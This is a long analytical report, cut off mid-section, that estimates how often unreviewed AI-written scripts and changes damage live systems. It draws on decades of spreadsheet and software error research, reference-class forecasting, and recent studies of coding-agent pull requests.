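# Error rates of unreviewed AI-generated code in live systems

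## What is being estimated

AI systems now write scripts, configuration, spreadsheet formulas and software patches for systems people depend on, and this code often runs before anyone has read it. Hardly anyone has directly measured how often such code does harm, so an estimate has to draw on related evidence from decades of research on spreadsheet errors, programming mistakes and failed software changes, and from a few recent studies that follow AI-written changes after they take effect.

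In a simple example, an employee of a mail-order company asks a coding agent to remove duplicate entries from the customer database. A coding agent is an AI system that writes code, runs commands and acts on the results with little or no human input. The agent writes a 30-line script that finds pairs of records with the same surname and address and deletes the older one. It then runs the script immediately.

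The script is *operational code*, meaning code that acts on a system in use. Configuration, database queries, formulas and patches count too. The database is a *live system*, which engineers also call "production", because real users, data or money depend on it while the code runs. The script is also *unreviewed*. Code written by a person is unreviewed if nobody except its author examined it before it took effect. Code written by an AI system is unreviewed if no person examined it, even if a second AI model read it and found mistakes. This is common. *Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) cites a count in which 61.4% of coding agents' pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) had no recorded human review.

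The script also contains an *error*, a mistake that is present in the code whether or not it has had any effect. Two people can share a surname and an address. What happens next depends on the data:

- The database holds no such pair. The script does exactly what the employee wanted.
- It holds a father and daughter, and the script deletes the father's record. An employee notices the same afternoon and restores it from a backup.
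- Nobody notices. The father's prepaid order disappears along with his record.

Only the last case is *damage*, which means a material loss that an error causes, such as lost data, an outage, a wrong payment or a data leak. The 30 lines are identical in all three cases. If the company keeps the script and runs it every month, an error that did nothing in January can do damage in June, when a new customer's relative signs up.

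Engineers have a standard vocabulary for this chain, and it conflicts with ordinary usage. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, Avizienis, Laprie and colleagues call a mistake in the code a "fault", which is "dormant" until it produces a wrong state in the system. They call the wrong state an "error" and the point at which users get incorrect service a "failure", and they stress that many errors never cause a failure. Spreadsheet researchers use "error" to mean what Avizienis and colleagues call a "fault", and this report does the same from here on.

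### Base rates and reference classes

We can estimate how likely the script is to do damage by studying the script itself or by finding out how often similar scripts have done damage. The second method uses a *base rate*, which is the frequency of an event in a defined class of cases, before anything is known about the individual case. The past cases used to calculate it are the *reference class*.

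The psychologist Daniel Kahneman explained the difference with a story, recounted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023). Some fifty years earlier, he and a group of colleagues were writing a school textbook, and he asked each of them to write down privately how long they would take to hand it in. All the answers were between one and a half and two and a half years. He then asked the group's curriculum expert, who had been as optimistic as everyone else, how similar groups had fared. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and the rest had needed seven years or more.

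Planners have since turned this into a procedure. They pick a class of past projects, establish the distribution of their outcomes, and place the new project in it. According to *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013), the class has to be broad enough for meaningful statistics and narrow enough for a true comparison. These requirements conflict for the customer script, because there are no published statistics on the truly comparable class, which would be deletion scripts that current coding agents wrote for customer databases and that nobody read. The philosopher Alan Hájek discusses the general difficulty in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, which is that one event falls under many descriptions and its probability can change with the description.

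Four classes are on offer here, and they give very different answers.

- **Spreadsheets.** Aurigemma and Panko (2010), in *The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software*, put the error rate after development at about 2% to 5% of cells, and almost as high for spreadsheets in use. If each of the 30 lines in the script had a 2% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.98³⁰, or about 45%. At 5% it would be 79%.
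- **Professional software.** Code starts out about as faulty as spreadsheets, but by the time companies ship it, testing has brought the rate down to 0.1% to 0.2% of lines. The same sum then gives 3% to 6%.
- **Changes to live services.** Operators of online services track their *change failure rate*, the share of changes that cause a failure needing repair or reversal. This skips over errors that never had an effect.
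- **AI-written changes.** Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found that a confirmed repair followed 4.5% of merged agent changes within 30 days ("merged" means accepted into the shared code).

Only the last class covers AI-written code, but its changes date from December 2024 to July 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

Even within one class, the definition of an error can greatly change the measured error rate. *Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2000) combines seven audits of real spreadsheets, which found errors in 24% of the 367 spreadsheets overall but in 91% of the 54 audited in 1997 or later. Most of the gap comes from one 1992 audit of 273 spreadsheets, whose author reported only errors large enough to warrant demanding additional tax. Older audits also used methods that were unlikely to find most errors.

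Kahneman advised picking several reference classes and, if they disagree, thinking some more. Here their estimates differ by a factor of ten or more, partly because they measure different stages of the same process, so it helps to consider each stage separately.

### The formula

> expected damaging changes = N × e × (1 − r) × m

- *N* is the number of changes in some period.
- *e* is the chance that a change contains an error.
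- *r* is the share of errors that a check catches before they take effect.
- *m* is the share of the remaining errors that do material harm.

Suppose, for illustration, that a company makes 10,000 changes a year (*N*), 10% of them contain an error (*e*), checks catch half of the errors (*r*), and 4% of the uncaught errors do harm (*m*). Then 1,000 changes contain an error, 500 of those get through, and 20 do harm. Without any checks, 40 would do harm. If the company doubled its output and nothing else changed, the number would also be 40, and checks would have to catch 75% of errors instead of 50% to bring it back to 20.

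Even for unreviewed code, *r* is not zero, because automated tests, AI reviewers and permission limits can all stop an error without anyone reading the code. The value of *m* must be estimated from errors that got past the checks, because these may differ from the errors that the checks caught. For example, a script that crashes on its first line is easy to catch and fairly harmless, whereas one that quietly deletes the wrong customer is harder to catch and does more damage. The formula also treats a faulty change as if it had one error, although a reviewer may find one of two errors and approve the rest. Finally, it counts all damaging changes equally, whatever their severity, so a wrong invoice for ten dollars and the loss of the whole customer database each add one.

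The formula explains much of the disagreement between the reference classes. A rate for code as people first write it is an estimate of *e*. A rate for shipped software is an estimate of *e* × (1 − *r*) after extensive testing. A change failure rate also includes some of *m*, though many failures that need repair cause no material loss. Substituting one of these rates for another can make the answer wrong by an order of magnitude.

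### Units: cells, lines, changes, sessions

Spreadsheet researchers usually report a *cell error rate*, the share of a spreadsheet's cells that contain an error (a few studies count only formula cells). They count an error only where it first arises. If one bad formula feeds fifty others, that is one error, although fifty-one numbers are wrong. In the experiment that Aurigemma and Panko drew on, an error that appeared in both years of a two-year forecast also counted as one error. So a cell error rate is a poor guide to how many wrong figures a reader will see.

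Inspectors of professional software count errors per line. Lines and cells are roughly comparable in difficulty, but an error rate per line gives equal weight to a closing bracket and a command that deletes a table.

Studies of AI-written code mostly count errors per change, but changes vary in size. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. After the company told its engineers to double their output with AI, the median AI-written change there had 66 lines, and the median of the other changes had 41. Suppose both kinds had the same error rate of 2% per line. By the same calculation as before, 74% of the 66-line changes and 56% of the 41-line changes would contain an error, so AI would look worse per change only because its changes were longer. In open-source projects, a rate per change would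 instead favor AI, because agents' changes there are smaller, as *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found when it compared 31,268 agent pull requests with 6,135 human ones. A rate per change from the company and one from open source therefore describe changes of different sizes.

A *session*, one stretch of work by a coding agent from request to finish, is an even looser unit. It may contain forty commands and no lasting code, or a single change. The mail-order company's script would be part of a session but would probably never become a pull request, so a study of pull requests would not include it. This omission matters because one-off scripts on live data are among the riskier things an agent can run.

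### What the proxies miss

Since researchers rarely see damage itself, they count traces that it might leave.

A *revert* is a change that undoes an earlier one. Reverts are easy to find and usually mean that somebody was unhappy with the earlier change, but developers repair many errors instead of reverting them. Reverts are also hard to track over time. He and colleagues studied a company where the share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly while the volume of changes tripled, and they warn that growing volume dilutes such a share. They call reverts and later fixes "short-horizon proxies" that miss defects, incidents and maintainability. A revert would mean even less for the customer script, because withdrawing the code does not restore the deleted records.

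A *follow-up fix* is a later change that corrects an error from an earlier one. It is hard to decide which later changes qualify. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues first counted any fix that merged within 30 days and touched at least one of the same files, excluding files that change constantly. By that definition, 22.9% of merged agent changes had a follow-up fix. They then used human annotators, and an AI judge whose labels they compared with human ones, to check whether the later change repaired something the earlier one had introduced. The figure dropped to 4.5%. The first figure is too high because busy files get fixed for many reasons. The researchers treat the second as a minimum because it leaves out repairs in other files, repairs after 30 days and repairs inside changes with some other label. It also leaves out errors that nobody has noticed. Many of the errors that people did fix will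 have harmed no one, so 4.5% is not a lower bound on damage.

*Incidents*, events that an organisation records as having caused harm or disruption, are the closest measure of damage. But somebody has to notice the harm, trace it to a piece of code and record it. Aurigemma and Panko point out that programming errors often cause a crash, while a spreadsheet error usually just gives an incorrect number, which the user may not recognise as incorrect. An error in the customer script is similarly easy to miss, because the script finishes normally and leaves a tidier database. Collections of incidents also tend to lack *N*, which is needed to calculate a rate. A hundred incidents among a thousand changes is a far higher rate than a hundred among a billion.

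### Are spreadsheets a fair comparison?

Spreadsheets from the 1990s are relevant to an estimate about coding agents mostly because of *r*. Panko (2016), in *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today*, shows that people make errors at similar rates in program lines and spreadsheet cells. Software developers remove roughly 90% of their errors before delivery, but spreadsheet authors seldom inspect their work in detail, so the errors remain. Spreadsheets are thus a long-running natural record of what happens when people write code quickly, skip the review and act on the output.

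*Detecting Errors in Spreadsheets* (2008) describes people writing spreadsheets by trial and error, copying and modifying, a style which the instant display of results encourages. A coding agent does something similar when it runs a command, looks at the output and tries again. Spreadsheets and scripts are also directly linked as forms of *end-user programming*. In *The State of the Art in End-User Software Engineering* (2011), Ko, Abraham and colleagues define this as writing a program for one's own task and not as a product for others, whatever the programmer's skill. Their examples include accountants using spreadsheets and system administrators writing scripts to glue systems together. The customer script fits that description well. Ko and colleagues add that such code can outlive its purpose, and that something "hacked together" for one occasion may later need serious engineering.

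Panko explains human error rates by how human attention, memory and quick judgement work. The first argument against applying those rates to AI-generated code is that nothing in this explanation carries over to a language model, so there is no good reason to expect *e* to be the same. Even if it were, it would not stay the same for long, because models change every few months.

AI systems may also make different kinds of errors than people do. Panko sorts the errors that make a spreadsheet's results wrong into mechanical slips (pointing to the wrong cell), logic errors (using the wrong method) and omissions (leaving out something the task required). In the customer script, a wrong column name would be a slip, treating a shared surname and address as proof of identity is a logic error, and failing to check for open orders is an omission. Human inspectors are fairly good at finding slips in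 short formulas and much worse at finding the other two. If AI systems make few slips and proportionally more omissions, human reviewers will catch a smaller share of their errors than the spreadsheet experiments suggest, and if the reverse is true, they will catch a larger share.

Some errors in agents' work have no real counterpart in a spreadsheet. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, a review of 164 scholarly works and 100 practitioner records, concludes that many apparent model failures start in the system around the model, for instance in its permissions or the information it received. A correct script with access to the wrong database is dangerous, and reading the script will not reveal the danger. Copies of one model may also repeat the same mistake in thousands of companies. This repetition does not change the expected number of damaging changes, but it makes a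 week with very many of them more likely than it would be with thousands of separate human authors.

The comparison is weakest for *m*. A spreadsheet usually does harm through a person who believes a number and acts on it, and that person might notice that the number looks wrong, whereas the script deletes the record itself. A value of *m* from spreadsheets would therefore probably be too low for code that acts directly on live data. This makes spreadsheet research most useful for learning what happens to errors when nobody looks for them, and how many errors a human reader finds when checking. For *e*, evidence on AI-written code should take precedence wherever it exists.

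## How often people make errors, and how the errors add up

People make errors in about 1% to 5% of tasks that take a little thought, such as writing a sentence, doing a sum or adding a line to a program. In the 1980s, researchers in several fields noticed that they were finding nearly the same error rates for tasks of similar difficulty. Simpler actions go wrong less often. *Thinking is Bad* (Panko, 2008) puts the error rate at about 0.2% to 0.5% for typing or pointing, and 2% to 5% for writing formulas or lines of code.

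Panko sets four large collections of industrial code inspections beside the laboratory studies of people building spreadsheets:

| Data | Error rate |
|---|---|
| More than 6,000 code inspections in industry | 1.9% of lines |
| National Software Quality Experiment | 2.0% of lines |
| 2,500 inspections at Cisco Systems | 3.2% of lines |
| 2.5 million lines at AT&T, over eight software releases | 3.7% of lines |
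| 14 laboratory studies of spreadsheets, 967 people working alone | 3.9% of cells |

The first four rates are probably a little low, because inspectors miss some errors, whereas experimenters know the correct solution and can find every error. Spreadsheet error rates also varied widely around the average, from 1% to 17% of cells in finished spreadsheets in the experiments that Panko lists. The highest rates were for formulas that link one worksheet to another.

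These rates cover only the errors that people leave in. People make many more and fix them as they go. Floyd and Pyun (1987), in *Errors in Spreadsheet Use*, videotaped 14 experienced users doing four tasks that involved entering and modifying spreadsheets, and counted over 450 errors, or about eight per person per task. *A critical review of the literature on spreadsheet errors* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports three experiments that counted errors at the moment of entry, with rates of 11% to 21% of cells.

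People notice some kinds of errors more often than others, which affects which errors remain in their work. *Revisiting the Panko-Halverson Taxonomy of Spreadsheet Errors* (Panko, 2008) describes a 1984 study in which C. M. Allwood watched students make 327 errors while solving mathematical problems. About six in ten were errors of execution, such as a miscalculation, and the students caught 83% of those unprompted. They caught 48% of their errors in choosing a solution method and 25% of their errors in higher-level mathematics. They never noticed when they had skipped a step. Skipped steps made up 9% of all errors, but 29% of those that remained at the end.

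A coding agent that runs its script and repairs whatever crashes probably filters its errors in a similar way. It fixes a misspelled column name because the error stops the script, but it may leave out a check for open orders because the script runs without one.

### Three experiments

In most of the laboratory studies, people build a spreadsheet from a word problem, and the researchers compare the result with a known solution. In the best-known early example, Brown and Gould (1987) had nine highly experienced developers build three spreadsheets each, and recorded them with a camera and a keystroke recorder. Of the 27 spreadsheets, 44% contained errors, or 63% if omissions are counted. Panko (2008), in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, points out that all nine developers got at least one spreadsheet wrong, so one or two weak participants cannot explain the result. Of the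 15 errors that Brown and Gould classified as leading to wrong numbers, 11 were in formulas and only three were typing mistakes. They noted that the developers did little planning before they started.

Such tasks may be too hard, or may require accounting knowledge that the participants lack, so Panko (1996), in *Hitting the Wall*, designed a task that almost anyone should be able to do. Seventy-two business students had to work out a bid for building a wall, in either brick or lava rock. The text gave the wall's dimensions, the price of each material, the crew size, the hours, the wages, a 20% supplement for fringe benefits and a 30% profit margin. The model solution had 25 cells. The students took the task home in a sealed envelope and had 45 minutes. Few found it difficult.

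The students made 30 errors in what amounted to 1,800 cells, a cell error rate of 1.7%, but 27 of the 72 spreadsheets (38%) were wrong. Eleven of the errors came from overlooking that each crew had two people. The text mentioned the crew size just before a sentence about "three eight-hour days", and Panko suspected that readers had to hold too many numbers in their heads at once.

*Are Two Heads Better than One (At Reducing Spreadsheet Errors)?* (Panko and Halverson, 1996) reports higher error rates on a harder task, in which students built an income statement whose model solution had 42 cells. Students working alone made errors in 5.6% of cells, and 79% of their spreadsheets contained at least one error. Pairs got 3.8% of cells wrong and groups of four got 1.9% wrong, but 64% of the spreadsheets by groups of four contained an error.

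### Logic errors, slips and omissions

The mix of errors changes with the task. In one experiment that Panko cites, 45% of errors were logic errors, 23% mechanical slips and 31% omissions. In a later experiment with the wall task, 44% were logic errors, 3% slips and 53% omissions. The passage about crews and hours caused most of those omissions. Slips were the smallest group in both experiments, which fits Allwood's finding that people notice most of their slips. The share of omissions seems to depend heavily on the wording of the request, so neither split is a good forecast for other work.

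Panko and Halverson also divided logic errors by how easily one person can convince another that they are errors. A "Eureka" error is obvious once somebody points it out. With a "Cassandra" error, a team member may warn the others but be ignored. Groups removed most omissions and did well on Eureka errors, but poorly on Cassandra errors. They also missed many slips, because whoever was typing made them quickly while the others were looking elsewhere.

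In a second experiment, groups of three made 78% fewer errors than people working alone, Panko and Halverson (2001) report in *An Experiment In Collaborative Spreadsheet Development*. The groups that worked most smoothly and had the most satisfied members were more likely than the others to make errors.

Methods that leave one person in charge have had smaller effects. Powell and colleagues review two experiments with students. Students who had learned a structured design method got 7% of their links between worksheets wrong, compared with 10% for the others. Students given a short list of advice on layout, formulas or testing averaged 4.2 to 4.6 errors, compared with 6.4 for those without it. These methods reduced errors by about a third and took much less labor than a group of three requires.

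### Experience and stress

Experience reduces errors less than one might expect. Panko reproduces a 1983 table by Swain and Guttman, who multiplied a normal error rate by a factor for working conditions. They counted people as skilled after six months on a task.

- At the best level of stress, novices and skilled workers have the same error rate if the task follows written steps. If it requires diagnosis and decisions, novices make twice as many errors.
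- Under moderately high stress, the factor for a task with diagnosis and decisions is 5 for skilled workers and 10 for novices. A normal rate of 2% would become 10% and 20%.
- At very low stress, the rate doubles for everyone.

By these figures, even a very experienced person fixing a live system during an outage would make more errors than a calm beginner.

On the wall task, undergraduates got 2.2% of cells wrong, compared with 2.1% for MBA students with little or no experience of building spreadsheets at work and 1.1% for MBA students with at least 250 hours of experience. Panko reports that the differences were not statistically significant, but the experienced group had only 17 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real halving of the error rate. Experience did not make errors rare, since about four of those 17 still produced an incorrect spreadsheet. Panko and Halverson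 gave the income statement task to 16 MBA students who averaged 630 hours of experience, and 56% of their spreadsheets contained errors.

### Overconfidence

People who build spreadsheets greatly underestimate how likely they are to have made an error. In the first of two experiments in *Reducing Overconfidence in Spreadsheet Development*, 35 students each built an income statement alone, and Panko then asked them how likely it was that they had made an error. Their average answer was 18%, but 86% had made one. When Panko later showed one class these results and asked who thought they were among the few with a correct spreadsheet, well over half raised their hands.

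Groups of three put the chance of an error in their spreadsheets at 13% on average, but 27% of the spreadsheets were wrong. They were better calibrated mainly because they made fewer errors; lower confidence contributed little. Other research has also found that as tasks get harder, accuracy falls but confidence falls only slightly.

One explanation is that people see the errors they fix but not the ones they miss. In the second experiment, the students' average estimate of the chance of an error fell from 49% before they built their spreadsheets to 38% afterwards, presumably because they had caught some errors and felt thorough. Another explanation is lack of feedback. Expert bridge players, who learn the result of every hand and analyze it, judge their own accuracy well. Blackjack dealers have as much practice but no reason to analyze the outcomes, and their judgment about blackjack is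 no better than a layperson's.

Panko then tested whether telling people the base rate of errors could substitute for feedback. Fifty-five students each did two spreadsheet tasks, and about half read beforehand that 80% of earlier students had made errors on one task and 40% on the other. The students who read this were less confident at the start, and 7 of 28 (25%) got both spreadsheets right, compared with 2 of 27 (7%) who had no warning. With so few students, the true effect could be much smaller, or the difference could even be due to chance. But telling people the base rate takes very little effort, so the experiment is worth repeating on a larger scale.

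Appearance affects confidence too. Panko describes a study by Reithel and colleagues, who showed people short and long spreadsheets with good and poor formatting. People trusted the long, well-formatted ones most, although a longer spreadsheet has more places for an error. AI-written code is often long and neatly laid out, so people may likewise trust it more than they should.

Overconfidence lowers *r*, the share of errors that a check catches, because people who believe their work is correct rarely test it. It does not change how many errors a script contains when its author finishes it.

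### How errors accumulate

Suppose that each step in a piece of work, such as one line or one formula, has a chance *p* of being wrong. Its chance of being right is 1 − *p*. If the steps are independent, meaning that an error in one makes an error in another neither more nor less likely, then two steps are both right with a chance of (1 − *p*)², and *n* steps are all right with a chance of (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In every other case there is at least one error:

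> chance of at least one error = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If the *n* steps make up one change, this is the *e* in the earlier formula for damaging changes.

If the error rate is 1% per step, the chance of completing 100 steps without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one error is 63%. The average is one error per 100 steps, but some scripts have two or three and others have none. The chance of at least one error is 40% for 25 steps at a 2% error rate, and 98% for 100 steps at 3.9%.

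| Steps | p = 0.1% | p = 1% | p = 2% | p = 3.9% | p = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 10% | 18% | 33% | 40% |
| 25 | 2% | 22% | 40% | 63% | 72% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% | 87% | 98% | 99% |
| 500 | 39% | 99% | over 99% | over 99% | over 99% |

The error rate in the first column is close to that of professional software after testing. Even at that rate, a 500-line program has a 39% chance of containing an error. A 100-line script has a 95% chance of being error-free only if its author makes no more than about one error per 2,000 lines, which is far fewer than people make without testing.

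Few people have a good sense of how these errors add up. According to Panko, when each formula has a 5% chance of being wrong, many people guess that the whole spreadsheet has a 15% or 20% chance. With only ten formulas, the chance is already 40%. In the warning experiment, students estimated the chance of an error in a single cell at 12.5% on average. At that rate, the 42-cell income statement would be wrong 99.6% of the time, but the students who got no warning estimated 40% for the whole statement. Specialists also make mistakes with this arithmetic. In *Hitting the Wall*, Panko writes that a 1% error rate over ten or twenty cells makes an error almost certain, but the formula on the same page gives 10% and 18%.

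### Are errors independent?

The formula's accuracy depends on errors being independent. The experiments allow a rough test of this because, for several groups, they report both the cell error rate and the share of spreadsheets that were wrong. If errors are independent, the formula should predict the second from the first.

| Task and authors | Cells | Cell error rate | Spreadsheets wrong, predicted | Spreadsheets wrong, observed |
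|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall, 72 students (1996) | 25 | 1.7% | 35% | 38% |
| Wall, 102 students (later experiment) | 25 | 2.2% | 43% | 35% |
| Income statement, 42 students alone | 42 | 5.6% | 91% | 79% |
| Income statement, 23 pairs | 42 | 3.8% | 80% | 78% |
| Income statement, 11 groups of four | 42 | 1.9% | 55% | 64% |

The predictions are fairly good. Most of the gaps could be due to chance, especially for the 11 groups of four. The clearest exception is the 42 students who built the income statement alone. About nine of them had a correct spreadsheet, whereas the formula predicts about four. Their errors were bunched, with some students making several and more than expected making none. Panko saw stronger bunching in the warning experiment, where many spreadsheets had no errors and a few had a great many. Three students handed in something that looked nothing like an income statement,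 so Panko could not count their errors.

Errors bunch together for at least two reasons. Some authors are more careful or skilled than others, and a single misunderstanding can cause errors in many lines. Cell error rates leave out much of the second effect, because they include an error only where it first arises. A study that counted every wrong line of code separately would find far more bunching.

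Suppose a coding agent writes a 100-line payroll script and assumes that the database stores salaries in dollars, when it stores them in cents. All twenty lines that handle salaries are wrong. If one script in ten contains a misunderstanding like this and the other nine are perfect, 2% of all lines are wrong, but only 10% of scripts are faulty. If errors occurred independently at the same 2% rate, 87% of 100-line scripts would be faulty. Fewer scripts are faulty when errors cluster, but each faulty script has many wrong lines and is useless or dangerous.

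An error rate per line is therefore not enough to work out how many scripts are faulty. A better choice for *n* is the number of separate decisions in a script. The mail-order company's script has 30 lines but perhaps six real decisions, including what counts as a duplicate, which record to keep and what to do about open orders. At 2% per decision, the chance of at least one error is 11%, compared with 45% when every line counts as a step. But these decisions are harder than an average line, so 2% may be too low. At 10% per decision, the chance is 47%, close to the 45% from counting lines.

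Bunching also affects how easy an error is to find. The twenty wrong lines are consistent with each other, so a reader who shares the agent's assumption will miss them all. Looking up how the database stores salaries will reveal all twenty at once.

Two people working separately can also make the same error. About 15% of the students in the first wall experiment forgot that there were two people in a crew. If pairs of these students built the spreadsheet separately, both would forget the crew size in about one pair out of 43, and comparing their results would not reveal the error. At the average cell error rate of 1.7%, both would get the same cell wrong in only about one pair out of 3,500. Two copies of one AI model working from the same unclear request may well agree on a wrong answer more often than two students do, since they have more in common.

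### From the laboratory to real work

Powell and colleagues warn against applying laboratory error rates uncritically to spreadsheets in real use. In real use, a team typically develops a large spreadsheet over a long period and uses it repeatedly, whereas in an experiment one person usually builds a small one in a short time and hardly anyone uses it afterwards. They quote the psychologist James Reason's warning that the need for control pushes experimenters toward trivial tasks and artificial conditions. They conclude that nobody knows how much these differences change the error rate, or whether the laboratory rate is too high or too low.

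Repeated use could lower the rate, since people may notice a wrong result and correct it. An experiment by Teo and Tan, which Powell and colleagues describe, suggests that this effect is weak. Students built a spreadsheet and then changed some of its inputs to answer "what-if" questions. In the second stage, they corrected 39% of their earlier slips and 30% of their earlier logic errors and omissions, but they also made new errors, and the total went up. Later changes to a script can likewise add new errors as well as fix old ones.

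Panko also criticizes the experiments, noting in *Improving Methodology in Spreadsheet Error Research* that they have used only a few tasks and that most participants were students. The wall task is a particular problem because Panko made it so easy that people make very few errors on it. Averages that include it could therefore understate error rates in ordinary work.

Panko's main argument for using the rates anyway is that methods with different weaknesses give similar answers. Experiments, industrial code inspections and the few audits that counted wrong cells in real spreadsheets all put the error rate at a few percent. This is good evidence that people make errors in roughly 1% to 5% of steps before anyone checks their work, though not for the specific figure of 3.9%. The agreement may also be partly luck, because auditors miss errors and do not all define them the same way.

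The experimental error rates are too low for many workplace scripts because real requests can be incomplete. In an experiment, the word problem contains everything the participant needs, and researchers count an error only if the spreadsheet departs from it. By contrast, the employee who asked for duplicate customers to be removed did not mention relatives at the same address, so a script that followed the request perfectly could still delete the wrong person.

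## Audits of spreadsheets in use

Researchers have also looked for errors in spreadsheets that organisations already rely on. They usually call this an audit, although Aurigemma and Panko point out that auditors normally check a sample, whereas most of these researchers tried to find every error. The people who wrote and used these spreadsheets had time to correct mistakes, so an audit estimates *e* × (1 − *r*), the errors that remain after whatever checking took place. One team also measured how much each error changed the results, and these measurements are the best evidence available for *m*.

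### The audits behind the 94% figure

Panko lists 85 spreadsheets that auditors inspected intensively for several days each, finding errors in 94% of them. The auditing firms Coopers & Lybrand, KPMG and Mercer did most of the inspections. The UK tax authority audited seven spreadsheets, a team of three led by Hicks read through a capital budgeting spreadsheet, and Lukasik rebuilt two financial models in another modeling language. *Spreadsheet Risk Management in Organisations* (Rittweger and Langan, 2010) notes what several of the auditors counted as an error.

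| Auditor | Spreadsheets | With errors | What counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercer | 30 | 100% | "Issues" that auditors raised with the developer |
| Coopers & Lybrand | 23 | 91% | Results off by at least 5% |
| KPMG | 22 | 91% | Errors that would matter to a decision maker |
| UK tax authority | 7 | 86% | Errors that required paying more tax |
| Lukasik | 2 | 100% | No stated threshold |
| Hicks | 1 | 100% | No stated threshold |

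Coopers & Lybrand, KPMG and the tax authority ignored small errors but still reported errors in 47 of their 52 spreadsheets (90%). However, the audited spreadsheets were not a random sample. Mercer's were the 30 most financially significant ones it had audited in the previous year. *An auditing protocol for spreadsheet models* (Powell, Baker and Lawson, 2008) reports that the tax authority's auditors could stop early if a spreadsheet seemed unlikely to contain significant errors, and that they inspected only a small subset in detail. The commercial firms' clients presumably sent them large and complicated models, since few people would pay for several days of work on a simple one. The 94% therefore describes big, important spreadsheets, and a typical office spreadsheet is probably less likely to contain an error because it is smaller.

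In their review of this literature, Powell and colleagues also object that several of the sources are unpublished and that most say little about their methods. Their most serious objection is to the data from Mercer, whose 30 models were drafts. Mercer's auditors counted the issues they raised when they first saw a model, some of which may not have been errors, and the developers then revised each model six times on average before it was complete. Without Mercer's models, the share of spreadsheets with errors is still 91% (50 of 55), but the average cell error rate is much lower. In an earlier version of Panko's list, which had three more workbooks from an industrial firm, the 43 spreadsheets with a known cell error rate averaged 5.2%. Mercer supplied 30 of those, and the other 13 averaged only 1.3%.

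The 94% figure returned to the news in August 2024, when a press release titled *Study finds 94% of business spreadsheets have critical errors* (2024) presented it as the finding of a recent study. That study, *Spreadsheet quality assurance* (Poon, Lau and colleagues, 2023), searched the literature and found 122 papers on preventing and finding spreadsheet errors, but did not audit any spreadsheets. The 94% appears in one sentence of its introduction, which mentions "faults" but not critical ones and cites articles from 2007 and 2009. The 2007 article is by Panko, whose figure comes from the audits of 1995 to 2004 described above. The 2024 reports therefore add no new evidence about how many spreadsheets are wrong.

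Other authors have repeated the figure with slight changes. Barowy, Berger and Zorn (2018), in *ExceLint*, write that a 2015 study by Panko found errors in more than 95% of spreadsheets. Rittweger and Langan credit the 94% to a 1998 paper, although the table they print under that date includes an audit from 2004. *Anatomy of a Spreadsheet Failure, Analysing the EuSpRIG Horror Story Corpus* (2026) relies on two publications from 2008 for its statement that the large majority of spreadsheets in use contain errors. Most of these citations lead back to the same few dozen spreadsheets, so the number of recent citations doesn't show that many people have checked the claim recently.

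### Fifty spreadsheets, 270,722 formulas

Powell and colleagues wanted an audit that others could repeat, so they wrote down every step of their method. They applied it to 50 completed spreadsheets from sources that included consulting companies, a bank and a college. The auditors were students or recent graduates in business or engineering, with several years of Excel experience and about ten hours of training. They ran two auditing programs, followed up the suspicious cells, and then read all the remaining formulas. Each audit took 3.25 hours on average.

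The auditors found 483 errors in 47 of the 50 spreadsheets (94%). One error can appear in many cells because people copy formulas. If a sum covers the wrong range and its author copies it into the next three columns, that is one error in four cells. The errors appeared in 4,855 of the 270,722 formula cells, or 1.8%.

The most common error was *hard-coding*, which means typing a number into a formula instead of giving it its own cell. A formula that contains a tax rate of 20% gives the right answer until the rate changes, and then someone has to remember to find and update it. Hard-coding accounted for 182 of the 483 errors, and without it, the cell error rate is 1.0%. Powell, Lawson and Baker (2007), in *Impact of Errors in Operational Spreadsheets*, give a range of 0.8% to 1.8% for these 50 spreadsheets, depending on the definition. They separated cells with a wrong result from cells that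 merely showed poor practice, according to *Error Estimation in Large Spreadsheets using Bayesian Statistics* (2009). The definition made an even bigger difference at the industrial firm mentioned earlier, where the auditors counted 1,832 cells with errors but classed only 241 (13%) as quantitative errors, which produce wrong numbers.

All of these rates are well below the laboratory average of 3.9%. There are at least three possible reasons.

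**The auditors missed errors.** Aurigemma and Panko report that commercial inspections take 25 to several hundred hours, compared with 3.25 hours here. The auditors also could not talk to the developers, so they accepted any suspicious formula they were not sure was wrong. The mix of errors suggests that they missed omissions in particular. Only 13 of the 483 errors (3%) were omissions, compared with 31% and 53% in the two laboratory experiments described earlier. Omissions are hard to spot without knowing what the spreadsheet was supposed to contain. If omissions made up as large a share of errors in these spreadsheets as in the laboratory, the rate without hard-coding would rise from 1.0% to between 1.4% and 2.1%.

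The rates have different denominators. A laboratory spreadsheet has a few dozen cells and little copying. In the median spreadsheet of this audit, only 10% to 25% of formulas were unique, depending on the program used to count them. *Correctness is not enough* (2008) criticizes the frequent publication of error rates without specifying whether they are based on all cells, all formulas or unique formulas. Its author had recently reviewed spreadsheets with up to 150,000 formulas, of which at most 350 were unique. Very large spreadsheets also dominate a pooled rate, and the largest in this audit contained almost a quarter of all the formulas. The median spreadsheet had 1,294 formulas, and the median number of error cells, among spreadsheets with any, was 41. That suggests a rate of about 3% for a typical spreadsheet, though dividing one median by another is only a rough guide, and this figure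 includes hard-coding.

Spreadsheets in use may contain fewer errors than those that students build in experiments. Their developers probably have more experience and motivation than the students, and people may correct errors over months of use.

The data do not show how much each of these contributes. The first two alone could explain most of the gap, so the lower rate does not mean that ordinary use removes half or three quarters of errors.

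### How much the errors changed the results

In their other study, Powell and colleagues examined how each error affected the spreadsheet's results. Two consulting companies, a large financial services firm, a manufacturer and a college each found five volunteers, who each provided one spreadsheet. The researchers asked for recent spreadsheets of moderate size that their developers understood well. Some were much bigger than requested, including one with 135 worksheets.

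The procedure had four steps:

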